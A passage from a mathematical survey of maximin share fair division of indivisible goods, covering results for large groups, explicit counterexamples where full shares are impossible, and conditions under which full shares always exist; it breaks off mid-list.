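A much smaller exchange is enough because of Dickson's lemma, which concerns equal-length lists of non-negative whole numbers. A list in a collection is minimal if no other list in the collection is at most as large in every position. The lemma is that any collection has only finitely many minimal lists, and that every list in the collection is at least as large, in every position, as one of them. Feige and Grinberg describe each exchange by a list that counts the kinds of bundle removed and added. Some minimal exchange removes and adds no more bundles of each kind than the huge one does. It replaces t agents with t + 1, where t is bounded by a number that doesn't depend on n. Repeating such exchanges brings the number of agents served up to n. Agents who lose their bundles along the way don't get another, so the method needs spare agents.

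Spares are unnecessary if there are at most (2 − ε)n goods. Each agent with a positive share then has at least εn single-good bundles in her MMS partition, since otherwise the partition would need more than (2 − ε)n goods. So the best εn goods are each worth a full share to everyone, and we reserve them. By repeated use of the reduction {1}, every agent can still divide the other goods into (1 − ε)n bundles that are each worth at least her original share. The theorem lets us serve (1 − ε)n of the n agents from these goods, and the remaining εn agents take one reserved good each.

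The theorem also removed a reason to doubt the conjecture. Feige and Grinberg observed that the known counterexamples for large n still work, with little change in the ratio, when there are spare agents. Together with the theorem, this means that no counterexample of that kind could keep the ratio below a constant less than 1 as n grows.

### A linear program that measures slack

To serve every agent, Lin and colleagues first ask what portion of the goods the agents could do without. They merge the least valuable goods until O(n) remain, and each agent loses only a small part of her share. They fix a threshold σ slightly below 1 and give each agent i a list $\mathcal B_i$ of candidate bundles worth at least σ to her. The list contains the bundles of her MMS partition, the same bundles with a small part removed, and the shortest runs of consecutive goods that reach σ.

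Write M[j] for the best j goods, and $x_i(S)$ for the weight that agent i puts on bundle S. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \lambda\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{S\in\mathcal B_i}x_i(S)=1 && \text{for every agent } i,\\
& \sum_i\sum_{S\in\mathcal B_i}x_i(S)\,|S\cap M[j]|\le\lambda j && \text{for every rank } j,\\
& x_i(S)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The equal weights on MMS partitions show that λ = 1 is always possible. A smaller λ means the agents can leave a fraction 1 − λ of the best j goods unused, for every j at once. For example, let σ = 0.9. If all agents value 10n goods at 0.1 each, nine goods make an acceptable bundle and λ is 0.9. If they value 2n goods at 1/2 each, everyone still needs two goods and λ is 1.

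The proof has two cases, depending on the total slack Δ = n(1 − λ). If Δ is at least 2R, rounding gives all but at most R agents a bundle. The procedure then sorts the requests by deadline and gives the r-th request the good ranked ⌈r/λ⌉. With λ = 0.9, this skips the goods ranked 1, 11, 21 and so on, so the goods left over include some of the most valuable. In general, at least (1 − λ)j of the best j goods remain for every j, which makes the leftover goods worth at least (1 − λ)n = Δ to each agent. This is enough for bag filling to serve the remaining agents, because there are at most R bags to fill and no good is worth more than 1, so each bag takes goods worth less than σ + 1 < 2 to any agent still waiting.

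### Prices when there is little slack

If Δ is below 2R, the leftover goods may be worth too little for this. But small slack also shows that the agents' needs are very similar, which the dual of the linear program makes precise. In the dual, each good has a price p, and $\zeta_i$ is the price of agent i's cheapest candidate bundle:

$$\text{maximize }\sum_i\zeta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(1)\ge\dots\ge p(m)\ge0,\quad \sum_{g}p(g)=n,\quad \zeta_i\le p(S)\ \text{ for } S\in\mathcal B_i .$$

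The n bundles of an agent's MMS partition cost n altogether, so her cheapest candidate costs at most 1. The two programs have equal optimal values after scaling, which gives

$$\sum_i(1-\zeta_i)=\Delta .$$

Since Δ is O(log² n), almost every agent has a $\zeta_i$ very close to 1. Lin and colleagues call an agent ordinary if $n(1-\zeta_i)\le L^4$. At most 1536n/L² agents are not ordinary, so the fraction of such agents tends to 0 as n grows.

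Under these prices, all the goods that an ordinary agent values at 1 − σ or less cost only O(L⁴) in total. If she removes a part worth at most 1 − σ from one of her MMS bundles, the rest is still a candidate and so costs at least $\zeta_i$. The removed part therefore costs at most the bundle's price minus $\zeta_i$, and summing over her partition gives the bound.

The common order now splits the goods at a single rank. Every ordinary agent values each good before that rank at more than 1 − σ. The goods after it cost O(L⁴) in total, because some ordinary agent considers all of them small. These later goods can't be worth much to any other ordinary agent either. If they were, she could cut them into many runs worth σ each, and every run would be a candidate costing close to 1. Almost all the value therefore lies in goods that all ordinary agents consider large, and each MMS bundle contains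 only a few of them.

The rest of the construction exploits this agreement:

1. Cut the ranking of large goods into a fixed number of intervals. Within each one, all but about a tenth of the agents give every good the same rounded value.
2. Set aside a small fraction of the agents, including all who are not ordinary. Group the others so that members of a group have the same rounded values at chosen ranks in every interval. The number of groups grows more slowly than any power of n, so the groups can be large.
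3. Pick a representative from each group, and select bundles from her MMS partition in proportion to the group's size. The selected bundles together must request exactly as many goods from each interval as it contains. Rounding leaves small shortages, which a few bundles from another agent's partition repair.
4. Turn the requests into goods. The repair bundles go to a few of the set-aside agents, and all the set-aside agents divide the small goods. Each group now has a few more bundles than members. The other set-aside agents choose first, one at a time, each taking her favourite bundle from a group that still has one to spare. The members of each group then take one of its remaining bundles each.

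A set-aside agent who hasn't received enough from the small goods values the large goods at almost n in total. Each group's bundles contain a nearly proportional sample of the large goods, so the average bundle is worth close to 1 to her, and her favourite is worth at least as much.

### Exchanging blocks of bundles

Feige and Grinberg compare agents' MMS partitions directly. Suppose first that all goods are large and come in a fixed number of types, with each agent valuing goods of the same type equally. A block matching divides two agents' partitions into small blocks and pairs the blocks of one partition with those of the other. Paired blocks contain the same number of bundles and the same number of goods of each type, so rearranging the goods in one block produces the bundles of the other.

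For example, suppose 30 agents divide 20 goods of type a and 60 of type b. The 17 agents in class U value each type-a good at 3 and each type-b good at 2, and the 13 agents in class V value them at 3 and 1.

| | MMS partition | Share | Bundles in the other class's partition that they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class U | 10 × {a, a}, 20 × {b, b, b} | 6 | 10 × {b, b, b, b} |
| Class V | 10 × {b, b, b, b}, 20 × {a, b} | 4 | 10 × {a, a} |

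Neither partition works for everyone, because the 13 agents in V accept only 10 bundles of U's partition and the 17 agents in U accept only 10 of V's. But the three bundles {a, a}, {b, b, b} and {b, b, b} can be rearranged into {b, b, b, b}, {a, b} and {a, b}. Starting from U's partition, we rearrange four such triples this way and give the 12 new bundles to 12 agents in V, one each. Six bundles {a, a} and 12 bundles {b, b, b} remain. The last agent in V takes {a, a} and the agents in U take one each of the other 17, so everyone gets her full share.

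The method works for large n because the blocks stay small. We can always exchange one whole partition for the other, but this uses a single block of n bundles. By Dickson's lemma, this exchange contains a minimal one, whose size has a bound that depends only on the number of types and on q. After we remove that block from both partitions, the remaining parts still match in number of bundles and in goods, so we can find another small block and continue. For two types and at most four goods per bundle, the general bound is 896 bundles per block, though three were enough in the example.

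Blocks may not divide a class evenly, so a few agents can be left over, like the thirteenth agent in V. They take bundles from the untouched part of the larger class's partition. An agent in V values these bundles at no less than her share on average. After scaling, all values are whole numbers, so every bundle she rejects is at least 1 below her share, and the bundles she accepts must make up the difference. Because each bundle's value is bounded, she accepts at least a fixed fraction of them, which is more than enough for the leftover agents when n is large.

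With more classes, different exchanges may need the same bundles. Feige and Grinberg choose a supplier from the largest class and use a second linear program to determine how many blocks of each kind to rearrange. The program has a fixed number of constraints, so rounding down a corner solution leaves only a bounded number of agents without a bundle. The program also reserves some of the supplier's bundles of each kind, and the remaining agents choose from these.

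When n agents have different valuations, almost every good can be its own type. Feige and Grinberg therefore divide the ranking of goods into a limited number of intervals and treat each interval as one type. Most goods lie in intervals that at least half the agents value uniformly after rounding, and the few remaining goods must be handled separately. ChatGPT models assisted with the proof, but they had worked on the theorem for many hours without success before Feige and Grinberg contributed new ideas such as block matchings.

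### How many agents are enough

The two papers give different estimates of how fast the best ratio approaches 1. Lin and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha_n\ \ge\ 1-O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}\Big)^{1/8}\right).$$

The constant hidden in the O is not specified, so we can't use the formula to work out when the guarantee passes 7/9. The expression inside the O also shrinks very slowly, and is still about 0.79 for ten billion agents, more than the population of the world. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the loss would fall to 2/9 only when the number of agents had about 1.1 million digits.

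Feige and Grinberg do give an explicit bound. A (1 − δ)-MMS allocation exists, for any δ below 1/4, whenever the number of agents is at least

$$n_\delta=2^{\,16\,\delta^{-2}\,(\log_2(8/\delta))^2}.$$

Matching 7/9 means setting δ = 2/9, which makes the exponent about 8,660, so the theorem requires roughly $10^{2607}$ agents. A guarantee of 90% requires about $10^{19{,}250}$ agents. Solving the formula for δ gives a loss of O(log log n/√(log n)), which shrinks faster than the loss in the bound of Lin and colleagues but is still far above the lower limit of order 1/(log n)².

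The proofs begin to work only at these numbers of agents, but better allocations may well exist for much smaller groups. Nobody has proved that they do, so 7/9 remains the best proven general guarantee for any group of more than four agents that could actually exist.

The algorithm of Lin and colleagues runs in polynomial time for every fixed ε, but that result is theoretical too, because one step may search through $(n+1)^{c}$ combinations, where c depends only on ε. With the constants in the proof and ε = 2/9, c has dozens of digits. The large-slack case is much simpler, but its constants are also large, so Δ can't reach 2R with fewer than 614,400 agents.

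### What the agents have to report

People may find it easier to say which of two bundles they prefer than to put numbers on goods. Lin and colleagues show that such comparisons are enough for the same guarantee. For fixed ε and sufficiently large n, their algorithm needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2\log m}{\varepsilon}+\frac{n^8}{\varepsilon^6}\right)$$

comparisons in total. Earlier work with comparisons alone had guaranteed half of the maximin share.

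The algorithm first merges goods into O(n²/ε) groups, small enough that each agent loses little of her share. It then builds a substitute valuation for each agent, starting with zero for every group and correcting it in rounds. In each round it uses comparisons to choose two bundles, A and B. A is her favourite among all bundles whose substitute value is at most her maximin share under the substitute valuation plus a small margin. B is her least favourite among all bundles whose substitute value is at least that share minus a small margin. The algorithm raises the substitute values of groups that are only in A and lowers those of groups that are only in B. Whenever B is worth too little to her, this brings the substitute closer to a scaled and capped version of her real valuation, so this can't happen in too many rounds. At least one round must therefore produce a substitute good enough for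 the algorithm for numerical values to use.

The theorem extends to chores: for large n, everyone can have a bundle that costs at most 1 + ε times her share. Lin and colleagues convert chores into goods by adding zero-cost chores until all bundles can have the same size, then valuing each chore at 2 minus its scaled cost.

All these guarantees assume that agents report their values honestly. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, study procedures, possibly with lotteries, in which no agent can raise her expected value by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that, without payments, no such procedure for three or more agents can guarantee everyone more than 9/10 of her maximin share in every outcome. Their instances have only n + 5 goods, few enough that a full-share allocation always exists, so the loss comes entirely from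 requiring truthfulness. The bound stays at 9/10 as n grows, while the best ratio for honest agents tends to 1. The best known truthful procedure that works for any number of agents guarantees only 1/6.

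## Instances in which no allocation gives everyone her share

It is sometimes impossible to give every agent her full maximin share, even if all agents are honest and computing time is unlimited. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of agents from three upwards. Later work has found instances in which some agent must fall further short of her share, but the largest known shortfall is less than 5%.

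### How good divisions can conflict

In this section, an agent accepts a bundle if its value to her is at least her full share. Every agent can partition the goods into n bundles that she accepts. In a counterexample, whichever agent's partition we use, several others compete for the same bundle.

Divide-and-choose always gives two agents their maximin shares, and it does the same for any group in which all agents but one have the same valuation. The smallest possible counterexamples therefore have three agents with three different valuations, or four agents with two different valuations, each shared by two agents.

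With three agents, agents 2 and 3 each accept at least one bundle of agent 1's partition, because the best of three bundles is worth at least a third of the total. If they can take different bundles that they accept, agent 1 takes the third and everyone gets her share. In a counterexample, they must therefore both accept the same bundle and reject the other two. The same must be true of the partitions of agents 2 and 3, and every division that mixes the three partitions must also fail.

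### The first counterexample

The three-agent instance of Kurokawa and colleagues has twelve goods, which we can name by the numbers in this grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}17&25&12&1\\2&22&3&28\\11&0&21&23\end{pmatrix}$$

In one instance with three agents, each agent values a good at 1,000,000, plus 1,000 times the good's number, plus a tiny correction. The correction is +3 on good 17 for all three agents. It is −1 on goods 25, 12 and 1 for agent 1, on goods 25, 2 and 11 for agent 2, and on goods 12, 3 and 23 for agent 3. It is zero on all other goods. Each agent's maximin share is 4,055,000.

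The millions force everyone to take exactly four goods, since no three goods are worth more than about 3,076,000. The thousands then rule out almost every way to split the goods into fours. The numbers in the grid total 165, so each bundle must have numbers that add up to 55. Of the 5,775 possible splits, only three achieve this:

| Split | Bundle with good 17 | Other bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | {17, 25, 12, 1} | {2, 22, 3, 28}, {11, 0, 21, 23} |
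| Agent 2's | {17, 25, 2, 11} | {12, 22, 0, 21}, {1, 3, 28, 23} |
| Agent 3's | {17, 12, 3, 23} | {25, 2, 28, 0}, {1, 22, 11, 21} |

The corrections rule out the three remaining splits. In agent 1's split, her own corrections cancel out, so she values every bundle at exactly 4,055,000. The other two agents each value the bundle with good 17 at more than 4,055,000 and the other bundles at 4,054,999. Only one of them can receive the bundle with good 17, so the other falls 1 short of her share. The other two splits fail in the same way.

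Some agent falls short of her maximin share by about one part in four million. For a larger number of agents $n$, the original construction needed $n^n$ goods. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang reduced this to at most $3n + 4$ in *When Can the Maximin Share Guarantee Be Guaranteed?*

### Why searches had missed such instances

Several research groups had looked for a counterexample by computer and found none. Kurokawa and colleagues explain that their instances are extremely delicate. For example, suppose agent 3 values good 11 at 1,011,001 instead of 1,011,000. Her share stays the same, but she now accepts the bottom row of the grid. Agent 1 can take the middle row and agent 2 the top row, so everyone gets a full share.

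Random searches were also unlikely to succeed because large random instances almost always allow full shares. Kurokawa and colleagues proved this for cases where each agent draws her values independently from her own probability distribution and the variances of these distributions all exceed some fixed positive number. The probability that full shares are possible then tends to 1 as the number of agents or goods grows.

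If there are many goods per agent, giving each good to someone who finds it unusually valuable is enough, because with high probability nobody then envies anyone else. If there are few, a matching can usually give every agent only goods near the top of her own ranking. Her MMS partition must then contain a bundle with no more goods than she received, all of which she ranks below her own, so she has at least her share.

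### Three agents and nine goods: 39/40

Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021), in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, found a much larger loss with fewer goods. Their instance also uses a grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\d&e&f\\g&h&i\end{pmatrix}$$

The three agents, R, C and U, value the goods in these positions as follows:

$$R:\begin{pmatrix}1&16&23\\26&4&10\\12&19&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad C:\begin{pmatrix}1&16&22\\26&4&9\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad U:\begin{pmatrix}1&15&23\\25&4&10\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix}$$

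Each agent values the goods at 120 in total and can divide them into three bundles worth 40 each. Agent R's bundles are the rows, agent C's are the columns, and agent U's are a pair, a diagonal and the four remaining goods.

| Partition | Its owner's values | Values to each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| R: {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i} | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
| C: {a, d, g}, {b, e, h}, {c, f, i} | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
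| U: {c, e, g}, {a, f, h, i}, {b, d} | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |

In each partition, the two agents who didn't make it both accept only the last bundle, so one of them gets 39.

To show that no other allocation does better, give each good the highest value that any of the three agents puts on it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&16&23\\26&4&10\\13&20&9\end{pmatrix}$$

These values total 122. If everyone received at least 40, each bundle would be worth at least 40 on this scale, and therefore at most 42. No single good is worth 40, which leaves two cases.

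- Some bundle has two goods. The only pair worth between 40 and 42 is {b, d}, at 42, so the other two bundles must be worth exactly 40. Good c, worth 23, can reach 40 only with e and g. This is U's partition.
- Every bundle has three goods. The bundle with good i must then be {g, h, i} or {c, f, i}. Both are worth 42, so the other bundles must again be worth exactly 40. Good d, worth 26, needs e and f in the first case and a and g in the second. These are the rows and the columns.

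All three partitions fail, so someone always gets 39 or less.

Feige and colleagues also proved that no instance with nine goods is worse. They began with exchange arguments that rule out most patterns of overlap between the agents' partitions. For example, let B be the bundle of agent 1's partition that everyone accepts, and let B′ be a bundle of agent 2's partition that the others reject. If B and B′ have no good in common, agent 3 can take B, agent 2 can take B′, and agent 1 can take the rest. Agent 1's two bundles other than B are worth at least two shares to her, and B′ is worth less than one, so she is left with more than one share. B and B′ must therefore overlap in any instance where no allocation gives everyone her share.

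Such arguments leave only two patterns. In both, one agent's partition consists of the rows, another's consists of the columns, and the third agent's consists of a pair, a diagonal and a set of four other goods. The patterns differ in which diagonal the third agent uses.

A computer then searched each pattern for the worst values. If we scale the values so that every share is b and every allocation leaves someone with at most b − 1, the worst instance is the one with the smallest b. The unknowns are b and the 27 values. Requiring only that each agent's own bundles are worth b and the bundles she rejects are worth at most b − 1 gives b ≥ 13. Adding conditions on the ranking of the goods and on a few more allocations raises this bound to 19. Feige and colleagues then added yes-or-no variables for the order of seven pairs of goods and for who falls short in each of forty allocations. This gave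 b = 40 for one pattern and b = 47 for the other.

The same search produced the 39/40 instance, which was then adjusted by hand to make the proof short. With more than nine goods, there might still be instances with three agents in which no allocation gives everyone even 39/40 of her share.

### Four agents and eleven goods: 20/21

The instance that Ezra and Garbuz found in 2026 has two pairs of identical agents:

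| Good | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Every agent values the goods at 84 in total and has a maximin share of 21. Agents 1 and 2 value each bundle in the partition {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i}, {j, k} at 21. Agents 3 and 4 value these bundles at 20, 20, 20 and 24, so only {j, k} would give either of them her share, and at least one of them gets a bundle worth 20 to her.

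Agents 3 and 4 can use the partition {d, g, j}, {a, e, k}, {c, f, i}, {b, h}. Agents 1 and 2 both value these bundles at 20, 20, 20 and 24, respectively, so each needs {b, h} to get her share.

A natural compromise gives one agent in each pair the bundle that both want. Agent 1 takes {b, h} and agent 3 takes {j, k}, and each bundle is worth 24 to the agent who takes it. Agents 2 and 4 must then divide a, c, d, e, f, g and i. Counting each of these goods at the higher of the two agents' values gives a total of 41, but two full shares require 42. The best they can do is 20 each, with agent 2 taking {d, f} and agent 4 taking the rest.

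A check of all $4^{11}$ allocations confirms that none gives everyone more than 20. The instance has only two types of agents, so it also limits the best possible guarantee for two types, which now lies between 4/5 and 20/21. For chores, a similar instance shows that no multiple of the share below 31/30 is always achievable.

### Rows against columns in larger groups

Adding agents to this instance can remove the conflict. Suppose a fifth agent, identical to agents 1 and 2, joins along with a new good worth 21 to everyone. All shares are still 21. If agent 4 takes the new good, the three identical agents and agent 3 can all get their full shares. A counterexample with more agents therefore needs a larger conflict among them.

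Kurokawa and colleagues solved this with an n-by-n grid in which some agents can divide the goods evenly only by rows and others only by columns. Feige and colleagues simplified the design. In their version for four agents, two agents have the row valuation and two have the column valuation, and each positive number is a good:

$$\text{Row:}\begin{pmatrix}11&19&19&19\\28&16&0&24\\28&0&16&24\\4&32&32&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Column:}\begin{pmatrix}11&20&20&20\\27&16&0&24\\27&0&16&24\\3&32&32&0\end{pmatrix}$$

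Everyone's share is 68. Row agents value each row at 68, but they value the columns at 71, 67, 67 and 67, so two row agents can't both accept a column. Likewise, two column agents can't both accept a row.

Other divisions fail because of a parity argument. Both valuations come from a single base grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5&5&5\\7&4&0&6\\7&0&4&6\\1&8&8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The base values in every row and column total 17. Both types of agent multiply the base values by 4 and add 3 to the corner good, which has base value 2. Row agents then subtract 1 from each good with base value 5, and column agents subtract 1 from each good with base value 1 or 7. A bundle with a base total of 16 or less is worth at most 4 · 16 + 3 = 67 to any agent, which is below her share, so each of the four bundles must have a base total of exactly 17. Since 17 is odd, each bundle contains an odd number of the six odd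 goods, so one bundle has three of them and the others have one each.

If the three goods are the 5s, their bundle must also contain the corner good, and each other bundle has one good from the left column. At least one of the two column agents then gets a bundle without the corner good and falls 1 short of her share. If the three are 1, 7 and 7, a row agent falls short in the same way. If they come from both the top row and the left column, their bundle can't include the corner good, so it is worth at most 67 to either type of agent. The one apparent exception, {5, 5, 1, 2, 4}, leaves no way to complete bundles for both 8s.

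Kurokawa and colleagues required that the rows and columns be the only even divisions of the base grid, which made the shortfall in their examples exponentially small in n. Feige and colleagues allowed other even divisions as long as some agent still got less than her share, which let them use much smaller whole numbers.

For larger groups, the construction combines a grid of about half the size with additional goods worth a full share each. It divides the agents evenly enough between the two types that at least two of each type remain, whoever takes the additional goods. The loss is 1 part in 1,232 for ten agents and 1 in 6,760,052 for a hundred, and it is at least $1/n^4$ for every $n \geq 4$.

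Gupta and Seetharaman use a grid of goods to show that counterexamples are hard to recognize. In one construction, two of the five agents rule out a division by columns. For each of the other three, four rows are worth T less than her share, and the fifth is worth 2T more. At least two of these three must take one of the four low rows, and anyone who does needs another T from a set of small goods worth 2T in total. An allocation that gives everyone her share therefore exists exactly when the small goods can be split into two sets of equal value, which is the partition problem. A more elaborate version shows that, for five agents, deciding whether such an allocation exists is as hard as any problem a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had instant answers to NP questions.

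### Error-correcting codes and the loss for very large groups

The grid has to grow with the group because identical agents don't conflict with one another. Ezra and Garbuz give every agent a different valuation so that any two agents conflict, regardless of who takes the goods worth a full share. Creating this conflict requires only about log n goods. For every sufficiently large n, every allocation in their instances leaves some agent short of her share by at least a fraction $c/(\log n)^2$ of it, for a constant c > 0.

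The valuations come from an error-correcting code, a set of strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in many places. Let $k=8\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. When n is at least 65,536, there are at least n strings of length k that are half ones and differ from each other in at least k/4 places. Each agent has a different string, which selects one label from each of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. For example, the short string 0110 selects labels 0, 3, 5 and 6. Each agent therefore has k of the 2k labels, and at least a quarter of her labels differ from those of any other agent.

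An agent's value for a good is three times a weight that is the same for everyone, plus a small correction that may depend on her labels.

| Good | Number | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | n − 2k − 2 | T | 0 |
| $Z_j$, one per label | 2k | T − H | +1 |
| G | k | H | −1 |
| $X_j$, one per label | 2k | $x_j$ | −1 if label j is not hers |
| $Y_j$, one per label | 2k | $H-x_j$ | +1 if label j is hers |
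| P | 1 | T − W | 0 |
| Q | 1 | T − kH + W | −k |

Here $H=17k^2$, $T=68k^3$ and $x_j=k(6k+j)$. $W$ is the sum of $x_j$ over an agent's own labels. This sum is the same for every agent because all the strings have the same number of ones.

Each agent can divide these goods into n bundles of weight T in which the corrections cancel:

- each D alone;
- $Z_j$ with a G if label j is hers, and with $X_j$ and $Y_j$ if it isn't;
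- P with the X-goods of her own labels;
- Q with the Y-goods of her own labels.

Her share is therefore 3T, or $204k^3$. Now suppose some allocation gives everyone a bundle at most k/24 below her share.

The common weights determine which kinds of goods go together in a bundle. There are exactly n goods of the heavy kinds D, Z, P and Q, and the other goods are together worth less than one share, so each bundle contains exactly one heavy good. All weights are multiples of k, and the corrections in a bundle add up to at most k + 1. A bundle lighter than T would therefore be at least 2k − 1 short, so every bundle must weigh exactly T. Each D is then alone, and each Z is with either one G or a pair $X_j$, $Y_j$ with the same label, because no other combination of light goods weighs H.

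With the corrections, the agent who gets Q loses k and can recover this only from Y-goods with her own labels, so she needs nearly all of those goods. If $Y_j$ is with Q, then $X_j$ lacks the partner it needs to go with a Z, so it must be with P or Q. The Y-goods already use almost all the weight available beside Q, so nearly all the corresponding X-goods must be with P. But the agent who gets P loses 1 for each X-good whose label isn't hers, so nearly all the labels of Q's owner must also belong to P's owner.

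Adding up the permitted exceptions, Ezra and Garbuz find that the two agents can disagree on at most 5k/24 labels. The code makes them disagree on at least 6k/24, which is a contradiction. Some agent is therefore more than k/24 short of a share of $204k^3$, a relative loss of more than

$$\frac{1}{4896\,k^2}\ >\ \frac{1}{400{,}000\,(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

For 65,536 agents, this loss is about one part in 80 million, compared with roughly one in $10^{18}$ for the grid. It is negligible in practice, but it matters for the theory because it rules out any guarantee whose loss shrinks like 1/n or any other fixed power of n, even though Feige and Grinberg and Lin and colleagues proved that the loss tends to zero. The instances have only n + 5k goods, and *On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige, 2026) shows that the number of goods in a counterexample must exceed n by at least the order of log n.

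### Limits on every procedure and limits on one

These counterexamples limit what any procedure can guarantee, regardless of its running time or how much information it has about the agents. The four-agent instance rules out any guarantee above 20/21 that holds for every number of agents.

A tight example for an algorithm doesn't show that full shares are impossible. *Maximin Shares with Lower Quotas* (2026) studies allocations in which agents must receive a minimum number of goods, and gives a tight example in which everyone must receive exactly three. The paper's algorithm can't guarantee more than 2n/(3n − 1) of the share on this instance, whatever target it uses. But the agents are identical, so some allocation gives them all their full shares, and a better algorithm could find it.

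The eight-good instance in *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents* limits the approximation ratio of every method that also guarantees one chosen agent her full proportional share.

If some allocation beats a procedure's result on an instance, that instance doesn't impose the same limit on other methods. Proving that no better allocation exists requires either an argument that covers every allocation, as for the nine goods, or a complete search, as for the eleven.

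## Giving full shares: few goods, simple valuations or a share over more bundles

Counterexamples to full shares require enough goods and finely tuned values. All agents can always get their full shares if there are only slightly more goods than agents, or if the agents' values follow one of a few simple patterns. Without these conditions, every agent can still get all of a weaker share, which she computes by dividing the goods into more bundles than there are agents.

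### Few goods

With n agents and n goods, giving each agent one good always works, because an agent's share is only the value of her least valuable good. Bouveret and Lemaître proved that every agent can always get a full share with up to n + 3 goods. Kurokawa and colleagues extended this to n + 4, and Feige, Sapir and Tauber to n + 5. Hsu (2022) also proved the n + 5 bound in *An Improved Lower Bound for Maximin Share Allocations of Goods*, by generating and checking a large number of allocations. No larger constant works for every n, because three agents cannot always all get full shares from nine goods.

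Larger groups can have more extra goods. *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees* (Hummel, 2023) proves the results below the first row of this table.

| Number of goods | Full shares always exist for |
|---|---|
| n + 5 | every n |
| n + 6 | every n except 3 |
| n + 7 | n ≥ 8 |
| n + 8 | n ≥ 1,446 |
| n + c | n ≥ 0.6597^c · c! |

Four agents can therefore always each get a full share when there are ten goods, but not always when there are eleven. Hummel notes that the groups using Spliddit were often small, with a few times as many goods as people, so these results cover only some practical cases.

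To see why more agents help, take an ordered instance with n + c goods, where c is less than n. We can assume every share is positive, since an agent whose share is zero accepts anything. Each of the n bundles in an agent's MMS partition then contains at least one good. This leaves only c extra goods, so at least n − c bundles contain exactly one good. The best n − c goods are therefore each worth at least a full share to everyone. Each agent can rearrange her partition so that these goods stand alone and the other 2c goods form c bundles.

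Agents can disagree only about how to split those 2c goods, and the number of possible splits doesn't depend on n. In a large enough group, at least c − 1 agents must have the same split. One other agent chooses her favourite bundle from it, the c − 1 agents take the rest, and each remaining agent takes one of the best n − c goods. The agent who chooses gets her share because the 2c goods are worth at least c shares to her. For c = 8 there are about 2.1 billion splits, so this argument needs nearly 13 billion agents.

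Hummel needs only 1,446 because the agents' bundles don't have to match exactly. Suppose three agents' partitions contain the bundles {20, 22, 25}, {20, 22, 26} and {20, 22, 28}, where each number is a good's rank. The third agent can take {20, 22, 28} without lowering the others' shares, by the same exchange as in the standard reductions. The first agent, for example, swaps goods 25 and 28 in her partition and then gives up {20, 22, 28}.

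The general step uses induction on c. Suppose at least c agents each have a bundle of k goods, and all these bundles share the same k − 1 goods. The other agents, at most n − c of them, each take one of the best goods. The agent whose k-good bundle ranks lowest in value takes that bundle. The remaining goods outnumber the remaining agents by only c − k + 1, so a smaller case of the theorem covers them if enough agents remain.

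For large c, a greedy argument does better. Each agent lists the c bundles of her split. Suppose that in some agent's list, at least j agents accept the j-th bundle, for every j. We can then go down the list and give each bundle to an agent who accepts it and doesn't have one yet. The other agents each take one of the best n − c goods, so everyone gets a full share.

If no list works, each agent can name a bundle on her own list that fewer than c agents accept. Everyone who names a particular bundle accepts it, so fewer than c agents name the same one. Since 2c goods have only 4^c subsets, there must be fewer than c · 4^c agents. Full shares therefore exist whenever

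$$n\ \ge\ c\cdot 4^c .$$

This allows about half of log₂ n extra goods, while Hummel's factorial allows only the order of log n/log log n. Feige raises the number to slightly more than log₂ n for large n by listing the largest bundles first and counting more carefully. The order of log n is the best possible, because the counterexamples built from error-correcting codes have only about 40 log₂ n more goods than agents. Feige also proves that every agent can get a full share with about 0.93 log₂ n extra goods even without additivity, as long as adding a good never makes a bundle worse. This covers agents who value a pair of shoes at more than the sum of what each shoe is worth to them alone.

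### Simple valuations

Amanatidis and colleagues proved that full shares always exist if every agent values every good at 0, 1 or 2. Full shares also always exist if each agent has two values of its own, a higher one for the goods it prefers and a lower one for the rest. Uriel Feige had shown this for agents who all use the same two values, and Ebadian, Peters and Shah had shown it for agents whose higher value is a whole multiple of their lower one. Zhang (2026), in *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations*, removed both restrictions and gave a polynomial-time algorithm.

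Zhang's proof sets a quota of preferred goods for each agent. Suppose an agent's share is 7, and she values preferred goods at 2.5 and ordinary ones at 1. With two preferred goods she needs four goods in total, with one she needs six, and with none she needs seven. On an ordered instance, a set of quotas works if it meets two conditions:

- For every k, the quotas of the k agents with the fewest preferred goods add up to no more than the longest of their lists of preferred goods.
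- All the agents together need at most m goods.

Zhang constructs n sets of quotas that all meet the first condition and together need at most nm + n − 1 goods. If every set needed at least m + 1 goods, the total would be at least nm + n, so at least one set needs at most m goods. The quotas in that set give everyone her full share.

Ebadian, Peters and Shah proved that full shares also exist when each agent sorts the goods into ranked classes and values each good more than all the goods in lower classes combined. For example, an agent might value any computer more than all the office supplies together.

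Teh combined the two ideas. An agent's least valuable goods may have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, up to scaling, or values from certain other short lists. She may also have any number of classes of more valuable goods, provided one good in each class is worth at least as much as all less valuable goods together. The classes and values may differ between agents. This covers all the earlier cases except pairs of values whose ratio isn't a whole number.

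Teh's algorithm orders the instance and chooses the acceptable bundle that lies furthest down the order. While k agents are waiting, it repeats these steps:

1. Test the bundles {1}, {1, k + 1}, {1, k + 1, 2k + 1} and so on until somebody accepts one. Let q be the number of goods in it.
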